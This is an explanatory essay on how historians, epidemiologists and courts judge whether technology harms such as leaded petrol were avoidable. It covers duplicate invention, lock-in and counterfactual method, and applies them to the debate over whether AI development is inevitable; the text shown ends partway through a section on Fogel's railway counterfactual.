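# Judging whether past technology harms were avoidable, and what that implies for AI

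## What it means to say that a harm was avoidable

Many technologies have harmed large numbers of people after coming into wide use. Historians, epidemiologists and lawyers each have ways of judging whether someone could have prevented such harm, and people who want to influence how artificial intelligence (AI) develops often base their arguments on those judgments.

Leaded petrol is a standard example. In February 1923, General Motors introduced the American market to petrol containing tetraethyl lead, a compound that stops engines from knocking. Several scientists had already privately warned the company's researchers of the danger. In *ETHYL*, Kovarik (2005) describes the result as a disaster that other choices could have averted, whereas most earlier historians thought the lead was necessary.

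If Kovarik is right, a few decisions in the 1920s did much of the damage, and it makes sense to look for similar decisions about AI. The lesson for AI is much weaker if lead was the only practical way to run efficient engines, because the damage was then closer to an unavoidable result of motoring. The same disagreement appears in current debate about AI. In *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) argue that Americans made the wrong decisions about social media and now face similar ones about AI. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) reply in effect that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the main course of technology.

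### Contingency claims and counterfactuals

A contingency claim is a claim that an outcome would have been different if some earlier choice or event had been different. An example is "Americans would have breathed far less lead if General Motors had picked another additive." This claim contains a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened if something had been different.

Historians use counterfactuals more than they sometimes admit. *Counterfactual History and the History of Technology* (Schatzberg, 2014) points out that anyone who writes that A caused B implies that B would not have happened without A. Nobody can rerun the past to check, but evidence can still count for or against such a claim. For example, some historians have claimed that slavery would have disappeared from the United States even without the Civil War. Schatzberg counters with Fogel and Engerman's strong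 evidence that slavery would have remained economically viable in the South.

Ben-Menahem, in *Historical contingency*, treats contingency as a matter of degree, so an outcome is more contingent the more sensitive it is to initial conditions. This report uses the word in that sense, which is narrower than the uses quoted in *Classifying Contingency in the Social Sciences*, where it can mean chance, unpredictability or free will. Bouterse (2016), in *Nature and history*, adds that contingency in the narrower sense has almost nothing to do with whether the universe is deterministic. It depends on whether the different paths open at some date would have diverged or converged. A person can believe that physics fixed every event of 1914 and still think that a world very like ours, in which Archduke Franz Ferdinand survived, would have had no world war. Another person can think the war would have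 come anyway, by a different route.

### Four things to name

"Avoidable" is an incomplete description until the speaker names four things: by whom, at what date, by which alternative act, and at what cost.

Who could have avoided a harm matters because different actors have different powers. A city could ban the sale of leaded petrol within its limits, as New York did for a time, while General Motors could have sold a different product to the whole country.

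The date matters because knowledge changes. People had recognised outright lead poisoning for centuries, but *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* dates the first convincing evidence that fairly low exposure lowers IQ to 1979. The claim that someone in 1923 could have foreseen poisoned refinery workers is therefore better supported than the claim that they could have foreseen lower IQs in children.

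The alternative act matters because different ways of removing the same cause have different results. Levine (2006) uses obesity as an example in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* Persuading people to eat differently and move more would affect the number of deaths differently from mass liposuction, so there is no single number of deaths that "ending obesity" would avoid.

Almost any harm is avoidable if cost is ignored. Air pollution researchers have had to deal with this problem when choosing a level of exposure to compare with the actual one. *Societal costs of air pollution-related health hazards* lists four candidates from a World Health Organization document, including the exposure that carries the lowest risk, the lowest exposure observed in a comparable population, and the exposure that would remain if every cost-effective measure were applied. Each gives a different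 estimate of how much harm was avoidable.

For decades, courts have judged whether a harm was avoidable using a test that specifies the actor, the date, the kind of act and a limit on the cost. Under the Texas statute on design defects (reproduced by FindLaw), an injured person must show that there was a "safer alternative design". That design must in reasonable probability have prevented or significantly reduced the risk without substantially impairing the product's usefulness. It must also have been economically and technologically feasible when the product left the manufacturer's control.

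### Five things that may be contingent

Much disagreement about whether a technology was inevitable comes from treating five separate questions as one: whether anyone invents it, whether people adopt it, how its makers design it, how widely people use it, and how long a harmful use lasts.

The timing of a technology's invention, its adoption and its design can each be open separately. Matthijs Maas notes in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that weavers worked for some five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733, apparently because nobody had seen the opportunity, so the shuttle looks like something that could have been invented at another time. Maas also writes that electric cars held an equal share of the American market in the 1900s before petrol cars displaced them, partly because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine. In that case, adoption could have gone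 differently. Aircraft design was open too, since Schatzberg argues that builders in the 1930s turned from wood to metal partly because metal stood for progress, at a time when wood still performed well.

Nuclear weapons show why the separation matters. Barnett and colleagues cite them as proof that humanity cannot forgo a technology with unique powers, since many countries built and kept them despite efforts to stop their spread. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. Both can be right, because the bomb may have been close to inevitable once physicists understood fission, while the number of states that hold it still depended on what governments decided.

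People most often forget to ask whether a harm's duration was avoidable. According to Kovarik, American sellers took leaded petrol off the market by 1986, and Europe had banned it by 2000. Even someone who thinks its introduction was unavoidable can ask why it lasted so long. Barnett and colleagues expect societies to develop technologies in roughly the same way whatever anyone chooses, but they allow that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible" for a transformative technology. That concession matters a lot for a harm that builds up year by year. Schneier on Security's *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) takes a similarly mixed position on AI, treating attempts to hold back the technology as futile but arguing for steering it towards public benefit.

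### The conditions a claim must meet

For a harm to count as avoidable, five conditions have to hold together.

**The danger was knowable.** A test or inquiry available at the time would have revealed it, whether or not anyone knew. Without this condition, a harm would count as avoidable merely because events could have gone differently. If General Motors had chosen a different additive only because it was cheaper, the lead would have stayed out of the air by luck, and people trying to make better decisions could learn little from that.

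**A workable alternative existed.** Schatzberg usefully requires that the alternatives historians rely on be actual plans, prototypes or production models that people took seriously at the time. His own case rests on the de Havilland Mosquito, a wooden aircraft that became one of the most successful of the Second World War. He acknowledges that he is extrapolating when he concludes from it that industry could have used wood on a much larger scale. A lack of prototypes doesn't prove that there was no workable alternative, because evidence of abandoned options does not always survive.

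**Someone had the power to choose it.** An engineer who prefers the safer design but cannot order its production does not meet this condition.

**The safer choice would have lasted.** A firm may fully control its own product but have very little control over the outcome if a rival would have sold the dangerous version a year later. This point is central to Barnett and colleagues' argument about fully automating human work. They argue that a company that holds back merely waits for others to do it. The argument is strong when rivals are close behind and the gains are large, but much weaker when one company holds the patents or a law binds all competitors.

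Calling a harm avoidable implies that the substitute would not have done as much harm. Under New Jersey Courts' *Design Defect* (1999), a set of model jury instructions, an alternative does not count if it makes the product no safer overall, even if it would have prevented the injury in the case at hand.

A claim that a harm was avoidable fails if any of these conditions is false. In practice, the conditions are seldom simply true or false, which is a reason to express the result as a number.

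### The avoidable share

The avoidable share is the part of a harm that would not have occurred under a stated alternative choice, as a fraction of the whole harm:

avoidable share = (actual harm − counterfactual harm) ÷ actual harm

Suppose a hypothetical industrial coolant injures 100 people a year for 20 years, or 2,000 in all. At the end of year 5, a rival coolant that would injure 20 people a year becomes available. If the maker had switched immediately, there would have been 500 injuries in the first 5 years and 300 in the next 15, for a total of 800. The avoidable share is therefore (2,000 − 800) ÷ 2,000, or 60%.

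Small changes to the story move the figure a long way:

| Alternative choice | Injuries over 20 years | Avoidable share |
|---|---|---|
| Switch after year 5, and keep to it | 800 | 60% |
| Switch after year 15 | 1,600 | 20% |
| Switch after year 5, but return to the old coolant after year 10 | 1,600 | 20% |
| Switch after year 5 to a substitute that injures 120 a year | 2,300 | −15% |

The negative figure means the switch would have increased the harm. If the first and third rows were equally likely results of the same decision, the expected avoidable share would be 40%.

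The avoidable share also depends on the period counted. Suppose the maker had only delayed the launch by five years and then sold the old coolant for twenty. The avoidable share would be 100% if the count stopped at year 5, but zero if it covered the whole run. Similarly, *Causal models in epidemiology* explains that the usual formulas cannot account for an exposure that merely brings forward an illness that would have come eventually.

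Public health has long used this formula under the name "attributable fraction". Gonçalves and Suzuki (2026), in *Effect Modification and Its Impact on Preventable and Attributable Fractions*, define it as the relative fall in cases had the harmful exposure been absent. They also show that the figure for a whole population is an average that gives the most weight to the groups with the most cases, so it can hide a group that the alternative would have helped little. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, offer a related measure, which divides the extra time a decision adds to a state of affairs by the total time that state lasts. By this measure, the maker's decision to keep the old coolant after year 5 accounts for 15 of the coolant's 20 years, or 75%. The avoidable share is lower because the rival product also injures people.

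Levine's objection applies to all such fractions. They measure preventable harm only if someone can name an intervention that would have reduced the risk by the assumed amount without changing any other risk. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* cites an estimate by McFarland and colleagues that childhood exposure to leaded petrol lowered the IQ of the living US population by a total of about 824 million points. How much of that harm was avoidable depends on the intervention. A different additive in 1923 might have prevented most of it, while a phase-out that began five years earlier than it did would have prevented much less.

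The share also reflects past exposure. Epidemiologists use "avoidable burden" to mean the future harm that a change made now could still prevent. *Beyond Attributable Burden* notes that this may be considerably smaller than the harm attributable to past exposure, for instance where exposure is already falling.

### Avoidability and blame

Whether a harm was avoidable depends on what a different act would have changed. That doesn't settle whether anyone is to blame, because whether a person ought to have acted differently also depends on their duties, their motives and what it was reasonable to expect of them. Courts separate these questions: even where a safer design was possible, the New Jersey Courts instruct juries to ask separately whether that alternative was reasonable in the circumstances and whether leaving it out made the product unsafe. In *Honda of America Manufacturing, Inc. v.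 Norman*, a Texas court likewise treated a safer alternative and a causal link to the injury as necessary but not sufficient for liability.

People can also be to blame for a harm that was unavoidable. A company that hides a danger has done wrong even if a competitor would have sold the same product the next month. The Cosmos Institute says Barnett and colleagues overlook this and argue from inevitability that nobody is at fault for speeding up technologies with bad effects. That inference would be a poor one, whether or not Barnett and colleagues make it.

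Avoidable shares also differ from shares of responsibility in that they need not add up to 100%. The Honda jury was dividing a single whole when it put 25% of the responsibility on the woman who died. Levine observes that the same heart attack can be attributable to both high blood pressure and high cholesterol, because removing either would have prevented it. Similarly, a manufacturer and a regulator might each have been able to prevent nearly all of a harm, and the regulator's failure does not reduce the manufacturer's share.

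### Which evidence bears on which condition

Dated letters, published toxicology and test records show what people knew, or could have found out, by a given year. Later recollections are less reliable because of hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more foreseeable once it is known. Patents, prototypes and rival products help show whether an alternative worked, and cost records help show whether anyone could have afforded it. Historians need statutes, contracts and minutes of the relevant meetings to learn who had the power to choose.

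Whether a different choice would have prevented the harm is harder to document, because it concerns events that never took place. The best evidence usually comes from places that chose differently, especially where law or chance exposed some people to a technology but not others in similar circumstances. These comparisons can also show what people used instead and whether it hurt them. Company documents can prove that executives knew of a danger, but they rarely show whether the substitute was safe.

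## Whether the technology was bound to appear anyway

Inventors who have never heard of each other often come up with the same thing at about the same time. People who think that holding back a technology merely leaves it to others usually start their argument from this fact.

### Duplicate inventions

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for an almost identical design. Ten years later, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that smelters still use to make aluminium. Barnett and colleagues cite both cases as evidence that invention follows quickly once its prerequisites exist.

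In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of almost 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and the trolley car. Robert Merton, another sociologist, later collected more than 250 and went further, claiming that duplication is the normal pattern in science, so discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton calls the duplicates "multiples" and says a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem.

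Duplicate inventions suggest what would have happened without a particular inventor. If Bell had died in January 1876, Gray would still have filed his papers in February. Ogburn added that having only one inventor is weak evidence that an invention depended on that person, since nobody has a reason to invent something that is already widely known. Other people might have started work on a telephone after Gray and given up when they read about Bell.

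Merton's view also allowed for genius. He thought that a great scientist does the work of a considerable number of lesser ones, and that without the great scientist, many different people would eventually make the same discoveries.

### Problems with the evidence

Bell and Gray's near-tie is good evidence that the telephone was within reach in 1876. It is much weaker evidence that any industrial society would have reached that point, because both men drew on the same published science and the same telegraph industry.

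Communities that lose contact with each other provide a better test. The economist Matt Clancy describes two examples in *How common is independent discovery?*. During the First World War, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the two sides' papers became less similar in topic each year until the fighting ended. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole areas that Americans had barely studied. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years when he asked a Soviet colleague for help and found that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. Still, Clancy sees no clear sign that renewed contact transformed the quality of mathematics. The most important results may have crossed the Iron Curtain anyway, or each side may have found them separately.

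Deciding what counts as the same invention is also difficult. Ogburn and Thomas list both Archimedes and Simon Stevin as discoverers of the principle of hydrostatics, though the two lived about eighteen centuries apart. A delay that long would matter a great deal to anyone a technology harmed or helped.

*How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Potter, 2025) is more careful. Potter took about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970 and looked for three kinds of duplicate: a plausible description of the idea, a serious attempt to build it, and a success or near-success. He found at least one kind for 105 inventions (55%) and a duplicate success or near-success for 72 (38%). The other 33, including the transistor, had only a duplicate description or attempt. Julius Lilienfeld patented a device similar to the transistor in 1926, about two decades before Bell Labs filed its own patent, but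 he almost certainly couldn't have built a working one with the materials of the time.

Potter tried to exclude copies, which is difficult. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways to vulcanise rubber, but Hancock apparently began only after studying a sample of Goodyear's rubber. Even inventions made independently can differ in important ways. Gustaf de Laval's steam turbine of 1882 was a different type from the one Charles Parsons built two years later.

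#### How often inventions have a backup

A list of inventions made independently by more than one person can't show how common they are, because it leaves out everything that had only one inventor. Clancy's review of studies that count both kinds puts simultaneous discovery at roughly 2–3% of scientific papers. Formal disputes over who invented first affected only about 0.02% of successful American patent applications.

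Clancy then asks what would happen if a researcher dropped an idea. If there is a 2–3% chance each year that somebody else publishes it, the idea has a 54–67% chance of remaining unpublished after 20 years. But important problems attract more people. In one database of protein structures, the most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. If somebody else has a 10% chance of finding an important idea each year, the chance that nobody finds it in 20 years falls to 12%.

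This helps to reconcile Clancy's low rates with Potter's high ones, and with Lemley's claim in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that two or more independent teams invent almost all significant new technologies at nearly the same time. Potter and Lemley study successful inventions. Clancy suspects that the ideas at risk of being missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them. Potter's list includes some such inventions and still has many duplicates, though he regards this as weak evidence against Clancy's worry.

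#### The inventions nobody made

Merton saw a deeper gap in the data. Historians know who made a discovery, but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. They also can't easily count the inventions that were possible but that nobody made.

Suppose that in some generation an average of one team independently succeeds at each possible invention. If the successes fall at random, about 37% of the possible inventions will have no successful team, 37% will have one, and 26% will have two or more. Historians see only the 63% that somebody made, and about 42% of those are duplicates. That is slightly above Potter's rate for successes and near-successes, even though more than a third of the possible inventions never appeared in that generation.

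These numbers are only an illustration, because real inventions vary in how many people pursue them. But they show that many inventions could go unmade even if duplication is frequent.

### How an early lead can decide the winner

Inventors may be bound to produce some kind of engine, but not necessarily the one that everybody ends up using. Economists call it path dependence when early choices or accidents tend to fix later outcomes because switching grows costly. The best-known model is in Arthur (1983), *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*.

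In the model, two technologies compete, and each becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, because users gain experience, makers improve the product, and spare parts become easier to find. Buyers arrive one at a time in an unpredictable order, and each chooses the technology that is better for them at that moment.

Suppose that town drivers value engine A at 10 and engine B at 7, while country drivers value A at 7 and B at 10. Each earlier buyer of an engine adds 2 to its value for everyone. Three drivers of each kind arrive in this order:

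| Buyer | Value of A | Value of B | Choice | Total sold (A–B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 10 | 7 | A | 1–0 |
| Country | 9 | 10 | B | 1–1 |
| Town | 12 | 9 | A | 2–1 |
| Town | 14 | 9 | A | 3–1 |
| Country | 13 | 12 | A | 4–1 |
| Country | 15 | 12 | A | 5–1 |

By the fifth buyer, A's lead is large enough to outweigh a country driver's preference for B, so everyone who arrives later will also choose A. If the same six people had arrived in the order country, town, country, country, town, town, B would have won by five to one. Buyers abandon their favourite once the rival's lead exceeds the strength of their initial preference divided by the benefit each adopter adds, which here is 3 ÷ 2, or 1.5 buyers.

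An observer who knows everyone's tastes can be confident that one engine will take over but can't say which. If popularity instead makes a technology worse, as when hydroelectric companies use up the best dam sites, buyers move towards the less popular option, and the order in which they arrive stops mattering.

The winner can also be the worse technology. Suppose all buyers are alike, A is worth 10 plus 1 for each earlier buyer of A, and B is worth 7 plus 3 for each earlier buyer of B. The first person chooses A, which makes it more attractive to the second, and nobody ever tries B. If everyone had chosen B, each buyer from the third onwards would have been better off.

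The model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) is deliberately simple. Nobody owns either technology or sets its price, and buyers can't wait to see what others do. In a real market, the owner of engine B might sell the first thousand at a loss to catch up. Arthur also notes that two technologies can share a market if the benefits of wider adoption level off. However, buyers who anticipate one another's choices can make lock-in worse, and standard taxes or subsidies do not easily undo it. This gives anyone trying to prevent a harm a reason to act before a dangerous design has a large lead.

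### The keyboard and the electric car

The QWERTY keyboard is the most famous supposed example of lock-in. Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in the 1870s to stop his machine's typing bars from jamming. As Arthur tells it, employers bought QWERTY machines, so typists learned QWERTY and teachers taught it, and the layout stayed in use after jamming was no longer a problem.

The economic historian Paul David popularized this story in 1985, arguing that the market had settled on an inferior layout. He cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak keyboard quickly repaid its cost. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in 1990. They found the Navy tests badly designed and suspected that August Dvorak, who stood to gain from his keyboard's success, had been involved in them. They also pointed to a government test in the 1950s that found no advantage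 in retraining experienced typists on Dvorak.

Liebowitz and Margolis seriously weakened the claim that QWERTY is a harmful mistake, but they did much less to weaken the claim that an early choice determined which layout people use today. A different layout might have become the standard and been no better. In that case, the outcome was contingent, but there was no significant harm to avoid.

The petrol car's victory over the electric car is a more consequential case. In *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption*, Taalbi and Nielsen (2021) use data on more than 36,000 passenger car models made between 1895 and 1942 to question the usual explanation that electric cars were simply worse. They argue that limited access to electricity held electric cars back. Writing in Scientific American, they report that electric cars cost more than petrol cars, but not after adjusting for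 performance, and that they averaged about 90 miles on a charge in the 1910s.

*Infrastructure killed the electric car* (Bakker, 2021) summarises another study's main counterfactual, in which the electricity grid develops 20 years earlier. Electric cars might then have reached a market share of 68–79%, and carbon dioxide emissions per car could have fallen by 60%. This is much better evidence than a story about a keyboard, because it quantifies the effect of one specified change.

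The study's result is still an estimate of what would have happened under different conditions, and no carmaker or city council in 1900 could have brought the whole country's grid forward by two decades, as the estimate assumes. So the study supports the claim that the petrol car's victory was contingent, but it is weaker evidence that any particular person could have prevented it.

### What people can change

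In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy concludes that people can probably have a large effect on the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but that major technological paradigms tend to appear eventually in some form. If history were rerun, he would expect different machines, but not ones that work on entirely unfamiliar principles.

His case for strong path dependence starts with the vast number of possible technologies, since many inventions are combinations of older ones. Researchers explore only some of these possibilities, rather haphazardly, and the few that gain an early lead attract most of the later investment. Against this, only a small share of the possible technologies may be useful, and many routes may lead to the same regularities in nature. Human inventors can also look ahead, unlike biological evolution.

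This seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence so far, although the boundary between a paradigm and a detail is vague. The car might count as a paradigm and its fuel as a detail, but the fuel matters more to people who breathe the exhaust.

### The Mechanize essay and its critics

Barnett and his co-authors founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. They argue that technologies form a tree in which each invention depends on earlier ones, and that people discover this tree rather than design it. Besides duplicate inventions, they cite similarities between societies that developed in isolation. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, he found irrigation, cities on street grids, currency, tax officials and professional soldiers, much as in Spain. They apply the same reasoning to AI. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became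 available around 2020, and note that OpenAI trained GPT-4 only two years later.

They accept that societies can reject some technologies. Societies could restrict nuclear power, they say, because coal, oil and gas did the same job at a similar price. They regard human cloning as a real exception so far, but they think it would take decades or centuries to give any country an advantage, so they consider one generation of restraint weak evidence. They firmly predict adoption only for technologies that offer "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". They include full automation because a machine that needs no human help can be copied thousands of times, whereas a tool for human workers is always limited by the number of workers.

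In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago replies that the Aztecs are a bad example. They put wheels on children's toys but did not use wheels for transport, even though handcarts would have needed no draught animals. Greek craftsmen built a complex astronomical calculator in the second century BC, and nobody built anything comparable for well over a thousand years. Drago concludes from these cases that having the ingredients for a technology does not guarantee its use.

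Barnett and colleagues could answer that wheeled transport eventually reached Mexico. Drago anticipates this and objects that a theory with no deadline can't be refuted. He makes a similar complaint about their focus on decisive advantages, since they can call an advantage decisive if the technology arrives and too small if it doesn't. The complaint is fair because their essay doesn't specify precisely, in advance, how large an advantage must be or how long the delay can last.

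The more useful disagreement is about substitutes. Both sides accept that a society can give up a technology when something else does the job, but Barnett and colleagues treat the available substitutes as given, while Drago argues that people can create them. His main example is renewable energy, which governments and investors supported for years before it could compete with fossil fuels. He wants the same effort put into AI that assists workers, before full automation removes the customers who would pay for it.

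Renewable energy is a good example of steering, but it took decades and large subsidies, and people burned a great deal of coal in the meantime. The example also doesn't show that AI designed to assist people could compete with AI that replaces them. Drago himself says only that competitive alternatives may exist.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that prominent disputes about the future of AI are best understood as subjective, philosophical disagreements about technological change. That fits the broadest claims, such as that the course of civilisation is already fixed. Narrower claims are easier to test, such as that researchers working in isolation make the same discoveries, or that cheaper substitutes make restrictions last.

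Many people who work on AI hold a position between those of Mechanize and its critics. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in 2025 that nobody can stop AI's progress but people can steer it by influencing the order in which developers build things, the uses they choose and the way they release them. An essay from the Hoover Institution likewise treats the wide use of AI as an established fact, but its meaning as dependent on the uses people design. This is close to Clancy's conclusion about technology in general. The position is also convenient for the head of an AI company because it justifies continuing to build, though it could still be right.

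### Technologies that people held back

People have also delayed or given up many technologies. Maas has gathered about 160 candidate cases. The research group AI Impacts has looked more narrowly for cases in which people had a strong incentive to develop or use a technology but held back. One of its examples is the vaccine challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out sooner whether a vaccine works.

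These cases show that people don't always build whatever is possible and profitable, but they can't show how often restraint succeeds. A list of 160 restrained technologies has the same weakness as a list of 150 duplicate inventions, because the cases in both were selected by outcome, leaving out those that went the other way. Some of the 160 may also have only been delayed, and others may be technologies that would have failed commercially without any restraint.

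A case directly challenges Barnett and colleagues only if somebody declined a large and immediate advantage. The abandoned nuclear weapons programmes come closest, although some of the governments that ended them had an ally with nuclear weapons.

### Why inevitable invention does not mean inevitable harm

How much harm a technology does depends on when it arrives, which version spreads and what protection is available by then. Clancy thinks people can influence all three (timing, details and sequence).

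Different inventors arrive at the same remedies, just as they arrive at the same dangerous technologies. Potter notes that many people came up with ideas for safety lamps because lamps were causing fires in mines. But a remedy that is bound to appear eventually still comes too late for people who are hurt before then. Drago makes the same point about computer security, where he sees no reason in principle why attack tools must come before defensive ones.

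The choice of design can matter more than the decision to invent, as measured by the avoidable share. For example, a product might injure 100 people a year for 20 years, or 2,000 in all. If its inventor refuses to sell it and a rival launches an identical product two years later, 1,800 people are injured over the same 20 years, so the avoidable share is 10%. If the inventor instead launches on time with a guard that halves the risk, and every rival copies the guard, 1,000 people are injured and the avoidable share is 50%.

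The second result depends on whether rivals follow. They might, because in Arthur's model an early design can become the one that customers and suppliers expect. But a dangerous design can gain the same kind of lead, and if the guard is expensive, rivals may leave it off unless a law or their customers require it.

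## Rules for reasoning about what would have happened

If someone estimates that a guard would have halved a machine's injuries, nobody can observe that alternative past to check. Scholars of wars and revolutions have the same difficulty because they study events that happened only once. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, notes that researchers who study few cases routinely test a cause by imagining it absent, although the method's standing is unclear. Scholars have proposed rules for using it well over the past century or so.

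### Weber's procedure

The sociologist Max Weber described the basic method in *Critical Studies in the Logic of the Cultural Sciences* (1906). The analyst takes one cause of an event, imagines it absent or changed, and asks whether the outcome would still have been likely. The answer depends on what Weber called empirical rules, which are generalisations about how people and things usually behave. They need not be scientific laws. Reiss (2009) finds in *Counterfactuals, Thought Experiments and Singular Causal Analysis in History* that historians rely on rough generalisations, such as that people tend to keep behaving as they have before.

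One of Reiss's examples is Victor Davis Hanson's argument about the Battle of Salamis in 480 BC, in which a Greek fleet defeated a larger Persian one. Hanson imagines the battle without the Athenian leader Themistocles, who got the two fleets to fight in a narrow strait. He argues that the Greeks would then have lost the battle and the war, and that the Persians would have suppressed Greek political culture. The last step uses an empirical rule: the Persians had already done this in Greek settlements they conquered, so they would probably have done it again.

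Reiss points out that this method identifies what made a difference, which is not always what caused the outcome. If the Athenians could have resettled and thrived in Sicily, the victory at Salamis would still have helped lead to modern Western culture, but that culture would have survived without it. Difference-making is the right thing to look for when judging whether a harm was avoidable, because a harm was avoidable only if a different choice would have prevented it.

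### Tetlock and Belkin's six criteria

Weber's procedure leaves a lot to the analyst's judgement. In 1996, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for applying it more strictly. *Squeezing Water out of Stones* (Virmajoki, 2020) discusses each one. The criteria cover the antecedent (the one thing imagined to be different at the start), the outcome, and the connecting principles (the generalisations that lead from the antecedent to the outcome).

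| Criterion | What the analyst should do | Technology example |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Say exactly what changes and which outcome should change with it | "If cars had been safer" is too vague, but "if every new American car had had lap belts from 1955" is clear enough to assess. |
| Logical consistency | Use connecting principles that fit with one another and with the antecedent | A story in which cars arrive sooner because nobody invented the bicycle fails if the cars need parts that bicycle makers developed. |
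| Historical consistency | Change as few well-established facts as possible | A carmaker can fit a part that it has already tested, but Napoleon can't have missiles. |
| Theoretical consistency | Use connecting principles that fit well-established theories | A story in which dearer petrol makes people drive more conflicts with basic economics. |
| Statistical consistency | Use connecting principles that fit well-established statistics | A claim that belts would have saved every driver conflicts with crash records, because some belted drivers die. |
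| Projectability | Test the connecting principles on further real cases | If a warning label would have cut sales of a solvent, sales should have fallen wherever governments required one. |

Even clarity is hard to achieve, because the same change could have come about in different ways, with different results. Virmajoki imagines finding no oatmeal in his kitchen. If his children had eaten it, he would have eaten bread instead, but if he had not gone shopping, there would probably have been no bread either. Similarly, "if the factory had not used the solvent" could mean that the managers had chosen a safer one or that the factory had closed.

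Theoretical consistency is harder to apply because experts disagree about which theories are well established. Someone who accepts Merton's view of invention will expect a rival to bring out the same dangerous product soon. Someone who applies Arthur's model may expect an early safe design to keep its lead. Both can meet the criterion and still reach different conclusions about what would have happened.

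Tetlock and Belkin found it disturbing that each school of thought could produce its own favourite counterfactuals. Virmajoki is less worried, and would map the outcomes that each credible theory predicts instead of choosing one theory. This seems sensible for technological harms, because the case that a harm was avoidable is stronger when several theories support it than when only one does.

### Choosing what to change

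The criterion of historical consistency, better known as the minimal-rewrite rule, is that a counterfactual should change as little of known history as possible. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, gives the example of asking how the Cold War would have gone without President Ronald Reagan. It is more plausible to imagine that the bullet that hit Reagan in 1981 lodged a few millimetres closer to a vital organ than to invent a complicated story in which he loses the 1980 election. A smaller change also leaves more of the real world in place, so evidence from it remains a better guide to what would have followed.

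A small change can still be a bad starting point for a counterfactual. Pascal suggested that Roman history might have been different if Cleopatra had been less attractive. Lebow calls such changes arbitrary because nothing in the circumstances made them likely. He prefers several small, realistic changes to a single unrealistic one.

Analysts also disagree about which facts should change the least. Zhao's *Counterfactual History & The Minimal Rewrite Rule* discusses Peter Bowler's *Darwin Deleted*, which imagines nineteenth-century science without Charles Darwin. Bowler concludes that theories of evolution would still have appeared, but that natural selection would have played a much smaller part in them. The historian Robert Richards replies that someone else, such as Alfred Russel Wallace, would probably have developed a very similar theory. Richards thinks that Bowler, although he removes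 only Darwin, has to ignore much of what historians know about Darwin's contemporaries.

Yuen Foong Khong's study of the 1938 Munich Agreement, which Reiss also examines, shows how an analyst can find a realistic antecedent. Khong asked what would have happened if Britain had confronted Hitler over Czechoslovakia. The prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, was too sure of appeasement to have done so. Khong therefore looked for politicians who then opposed it and could plausibly have been prime minister, and found Anthony Eden, Duff Cooper and Winston Churchill.

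Reiss points out that imagining Churchill as prime minister changes more than the policy at Munich. Churchill would probably have rearmed Britain faster, so the extra weapons might have caused a different outcome. Similarly, a historian might imagine a more cautious chief executive who would have recalled a product, but that person might also have improved the factory's testing. The historian could then credit the recall with preventing injuries that the testing prevented.

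#### Options that people considered at the time

Some historians want a stricter rule. Niall Ferguson would allow only alternatives that records from the time show people considered, which is close to Schatzberg's demand for plans, prototypes or production models. Lebow objects that Ferguson's rule excludes accidents, illnesses, impulsive acts and the ideas of anyone who left no records.

His objection is weaker when the question is whether a harm was avoidable. That depends on whether somebody could have chosen differently, and a written proposal is good evidence that somebody could have. But Ferguson's rule is still too strict for this purpose. Managers who never ran a cheap safety test may have left no record of considering it, even though they could easily have ordered it.

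Lebow's discussion of the Black Death shows the opposite mistake. Some historians have argued that timely public health measures could have greatly reduced deaths in fourteenth-century Europe. To take those measures, the authorities would have had to recognise that people could affect the spread of the disease, and they would have needed the power to restrict travel and trade over the objections of wealthy merchants. Lebow considers both unrealistic for the period, so nobody was in a position to choose the measures, even though they might have worked.

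### Critical junctures

Analysts often look for an antecedent in a critical juncture, a short period in which several outcomes are open and a choice has lasting effects. Path dependence helps explain why such periods end. In the earlier example of two competing engines, every new driver chooses engine A once it is two sales ahead. Persuading one driver to buy B at that point reopens the contest. If A is 100 sales ahead, reopening it takes 99 such drivers in a row. The juncture closes gradually, and the number of choices an analyst would have to change roughly measures how far it has closed.

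Critical junctures are easy to name afterwards, and few people remember periods that seemed just as open but led to nothing. The case that a period was a critical juncture is stronger if people at the time treated the matter as undecided, for example by paying for trials of competing designs.

### Fogel's railways

Robert Fogel's *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964) is the classic example of a counterfactual worked out with numbers. Many historians had assumed that the United States could not have grown as it did without railways. Fogel tested this by estimating the "social saving", the extra amount Americans would have paid to move one year's freight by other means.

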